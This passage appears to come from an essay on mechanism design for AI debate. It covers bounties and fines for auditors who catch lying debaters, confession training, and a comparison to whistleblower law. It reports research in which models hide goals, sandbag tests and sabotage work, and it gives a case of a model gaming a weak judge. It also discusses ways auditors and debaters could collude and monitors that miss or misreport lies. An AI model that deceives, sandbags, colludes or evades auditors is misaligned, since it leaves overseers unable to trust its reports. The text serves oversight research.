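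### From planted errors to real ones

An early test of this kind of training was encouraging. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors could test their bugs on a critic model, and OpenAI asked them to use only bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts. OpenAI then trained critics based on GPT-4 to write comments that contractors rated highly.

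Contractors preferred the models' comments to those of paid human reviewers more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs and 63% of the time on code with natural mistakes. Much of the models' skill therefore carried over to natural mistakes. Models trained without any inserted bugs did much worse on both kinds of code.

The critics also found problems outside code. OpenAI ran one on ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, people read its comments, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without a critic's help, a second contractor rated such examples that poorly only 6% of the time. But ChatGPT's bugs were natural mistakes, whereas a debater writes its lies to survive scrutiny.

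Work on deception itself is less encouraging. Cooney and colleagues found that three of their lie detectors did much worse on trained lies than on prompted ones. To find out why, they told ordinary models to keep one of the secrets that the trained models had kept, the user's gender. Two of the detectors still did badly, so an unfamiliar kind of lie seems to have been enough to make them fail. The third scored 0.85 on the instructed secret, which suggests that training had made the lies harder for it to detect.

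Another limit is that labelling a statement as a lie requires showing what the model believes. As Cooney and colleagues point out, researchers can therefore plant only lies that somebody can detect in at least one setting. The lies that auditors most need to find may be ones that nobody knows how to plant.

Designers can at least test how far an auditor's skill carries over to new kinds of lie by keeping some kinds out of training. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* describes a test like this, in which detectors are trained on models told to deceive and then tested on other kinds of lie, such as a model pretending not to know an answer because the user has harmful plans. For debate, the test set should include real lies that spot-checks have confirmed.

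### Auditing models with hidden behaviour

Researchers have tested auditors more often on whole models than on debate records. In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden flaw and another tries to find it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI auditors built for such games in 2025. One had to discover the goal of a model trained to keep it secret. It succeeded in only 13% of attempts, partly because it tended to keep pursuing its first hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many copies and combined their findings, success rose to 42%. Another auditor searched for any worrying behaviour and found seven of ten planted ones, but a person had to review the many conversations it flagged. Anthropic warns that planted behaviours may not resemble those of real models.

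*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 56 models trained not to admit their hidden behaviours. An AI auditor identified the behaviour about 37% of the time using ordinary conversation, and more than half the time with the best tools. It could make up to ten guesses per model and succeeded if any one was correct. If an auditor had to pay a penalty for each wrong guess, nine wrong guesses and one correct one would be profitable only if the bounty was more than nine times the penalty. Models that had learned the behaviour from invented documents describing it were much easier to catch than those that had learned it from example conversations, so success on one kind of model is a poor guide to success on the other.

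Human auditors can also do badly. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of three or four people looked for models that were deliberately underperforming on tests. Two of the five models were, and the other three were harmless decoys made to attract suspicion. With 160 hours of work, the team classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the two underperformers and accused all three decoys. After they were also allowed to train the models, they classified two correctly.

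Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report a better result on an easier problem. They trained three Claude models to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI auditor tested all five and wrote a report on each. A human researcher then had two hours to review the evidence, and identified every model correctly. The AI auditor's reports had flagged only one saboteur. Its summaries of single conversations had almost always mentioned the sabotage, but the reports missed it among many signs of milder misbehaviour. This is a good reason to pay auditors for specific accusations instead of an overall rating.

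Cheaper detectors could help auditors decide what to read. Zhang and colleagues replayed agents' transcripts through another model and trained simple classifiers on its activations. When set to flag 1% of honest turns, the classifier for false claims caught seven of 37 deceptive transcripts. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. But the agents' runs averaged 16 turns, so if false alarms are independent, flagging 1% of honest turns would flag about 15% of honest runs, and flagging 5% would flag more than half.

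### Earning bounties without finding serious lies

A bounty for every falsehood encourages trivial accusations. If Bob said that a 17-hour flight takes 16 hours, the error would hardly be worth an expert's time. McAleese and colleagues found that critics caught more bugs when they made more claims, but also quibbled more and invented more bugs. Designers could limit the number of accusations per debate and pay only for claims that affected the verdict, using the same deletion test as for fines.

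A debater and an auditor could also work together. If the bounty is larger than the fine, Bob can tell an obvious lie, let the auditor report it, and leave the pair better off, so the fine has to exceed the bounty. The same problem arises in TrueBit. With a deposit of 10 units of currency and an expected jackpot of 1,000, someone who played both solver and verifier could make 990 by challenging their own bad answer. TrueBit keeps verifiers from gaining by claiming one jackpot under many names. Each of *k* challengers receives the jackpot divided by 2<sup>*k* − 1</sup>, so two names together collect no more than one, and three collect less.

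Larger fines won't stop an auditor from keeping quiet to protect the debater. This could happen if both are copies of a model that acts to help its lies succeed, so another company's model would be a safer auditor. Planted lies will expose a silent auditor unless it can tell them from the debater's own lies and report only the planted ones. To make this harder, designers could have a copy of the debater write some of the planted lies.

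### Who checks the auditor

The expensive checker reviews each accusation the auditor makes, but it has nothing to review when the auditor misses a lie. Designers also need to recheck a random sample of the debates that the auditor passed. A second auditor could do some of this work, but somebody would then have to check the second auditor. The chain of checks can end with a human expert, because checking one quoted claim takes far less time than auditing a whole debate.

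One of the harmless models in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment shows why this is necessary. The researchers hadn't trained it to sabotage anything, yet when it acted as a monitor in one test, it gave a clearly false and misleading report.

An auditor's confidence may not reveal when the auditor is wrong. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) studied debates between a model called the Constructor and one called the Auditor. They tried to detect serious reasoning failures from the probabilities each model gave to its own words. Detection scored 0.804 for the Constructor but only 0.634 for the Auditor, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The study covered faulty reasoning on a grading task, with no bounties. Still, an auditor whose confidence is a poor guide to its own reasoning failures will also misjudge when to accuse, so designers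 should base the bounty and penalty on its measured record.

That record should include honest debates that look suspicious, like Taylor and colleagues' decoys. Otherwise an auditor could score well by accusing anyone who sounds evasive.

### Letting a debater turn itself in

The debater may be better placed than any auditor to identify its own lies. In late 2025, OpenAI published a method of training models to confess. After answering a question, the model writes a second text listing which instructions it followed and which it broke. A judge rewards this confession only for honesty, and a model that admits cheating keeps any reward it got by cheating. Barak, Wu and colleagues compare the method to an "anonymous tip line" in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026).

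They expect honesty to win because it is easier. Even if the judge would believe half of all false denials, confessing earns more as long as the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time. A model that cheated on purpose can usually show exactly how.

In one test, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. As training went on, the judge became worse at noticing broken rules in the answers. Although the same judge also graded the confessions, their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

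Barak and colleagues also report limits. Models confessed less reliably when they had broken a rule out of confusion, but this matters less here because a fine for lying should spare honest mistakes. On a test of deliberate underperformance, trained models often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say why. A model may also answer questions honestly while leaving out problems nobody asked about. *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) found that models can also learn to flag misconduct as it happens.

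OpenAI's scheme provides information but doesn't deter lying. If Bob keeps the win he got by lying and also gets a reward for admitting the lie, he does better than if he had conceded. Designers could take back the win and add a small penalty, but then he would confess only if staying silent left him worse off.

Suppose that Bob forfeits his win and loses another half a win if he confesses to a lie, and that auditors catch 3% of unconfessed lies. If the fine for a caught lie is 32 wins, staying silent is worth 0.97 − 0.96, or about zero, so he has no reason to confess and lose half a win. If the fine is 64 wins, staying silent is worth −0.95, confessing −0.5, and conceding honestly 0. His best option is then never to lie, and his second best is to confess. Confessions could also help training, since a penalty of half a win on most lies is easier to learn from than a huge fine on a few. But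 Bob will confess only if he has already learned to avoid the huge fine.

### Whistleblower awards

The False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the federal government, also pays people to report deception. A private person can sue on the government's behalf by filing a sealed complaint and giving the government their evidence. The Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. The whistleblower usually gets 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the government takes over, or 25% to 30% if it doesn't.

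The defendant generally owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. A fraud that cost the government $1 million could cost the company over $3 million and earn the whistleblower roughly $450,000 to $900,000. The award is always smaller than the payment, so a company can't profit by arranging a fraud and having a friend report it. Courts can also reduce the award of a whistleblower who planned the fraud.

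The law also gives a discount for self-reporting. A company may owe double the loss instead of triple if it discloses everything it knows within 30 days, before any case has begun and without knowing of an investigation, and then cooperates fully. The company is still worse off than if it had been honest, as Bob is when he loses half a win for confessing.

False accusers face only a mild penalty. A defendant who wins after the government declined to join the suit can recover legal fees if the suit was clearly frivolous or meant to harass. By the formula for accusations, this should encourage people to sue on fairly weak evidence. But whistleblowers often risk their jobs, which gives them another reason to hesitate. The law entitles those punished for reporting to reinstatement and double back pay, but this doesn't fully remove the risk. An auditor model has no job to lose and can file thousands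 of accusations a day, so deterring false accusations depends more on the penalty for making them.

Whistleblowers are often insiders. A hospital billing clerk may have seen someone write the false invoices, while an auditor model has access only to what the debaters said and read. If a debater invents an unrecorded phone call, the transcript contains no evidence against the claim, and only that debater could report the lie.
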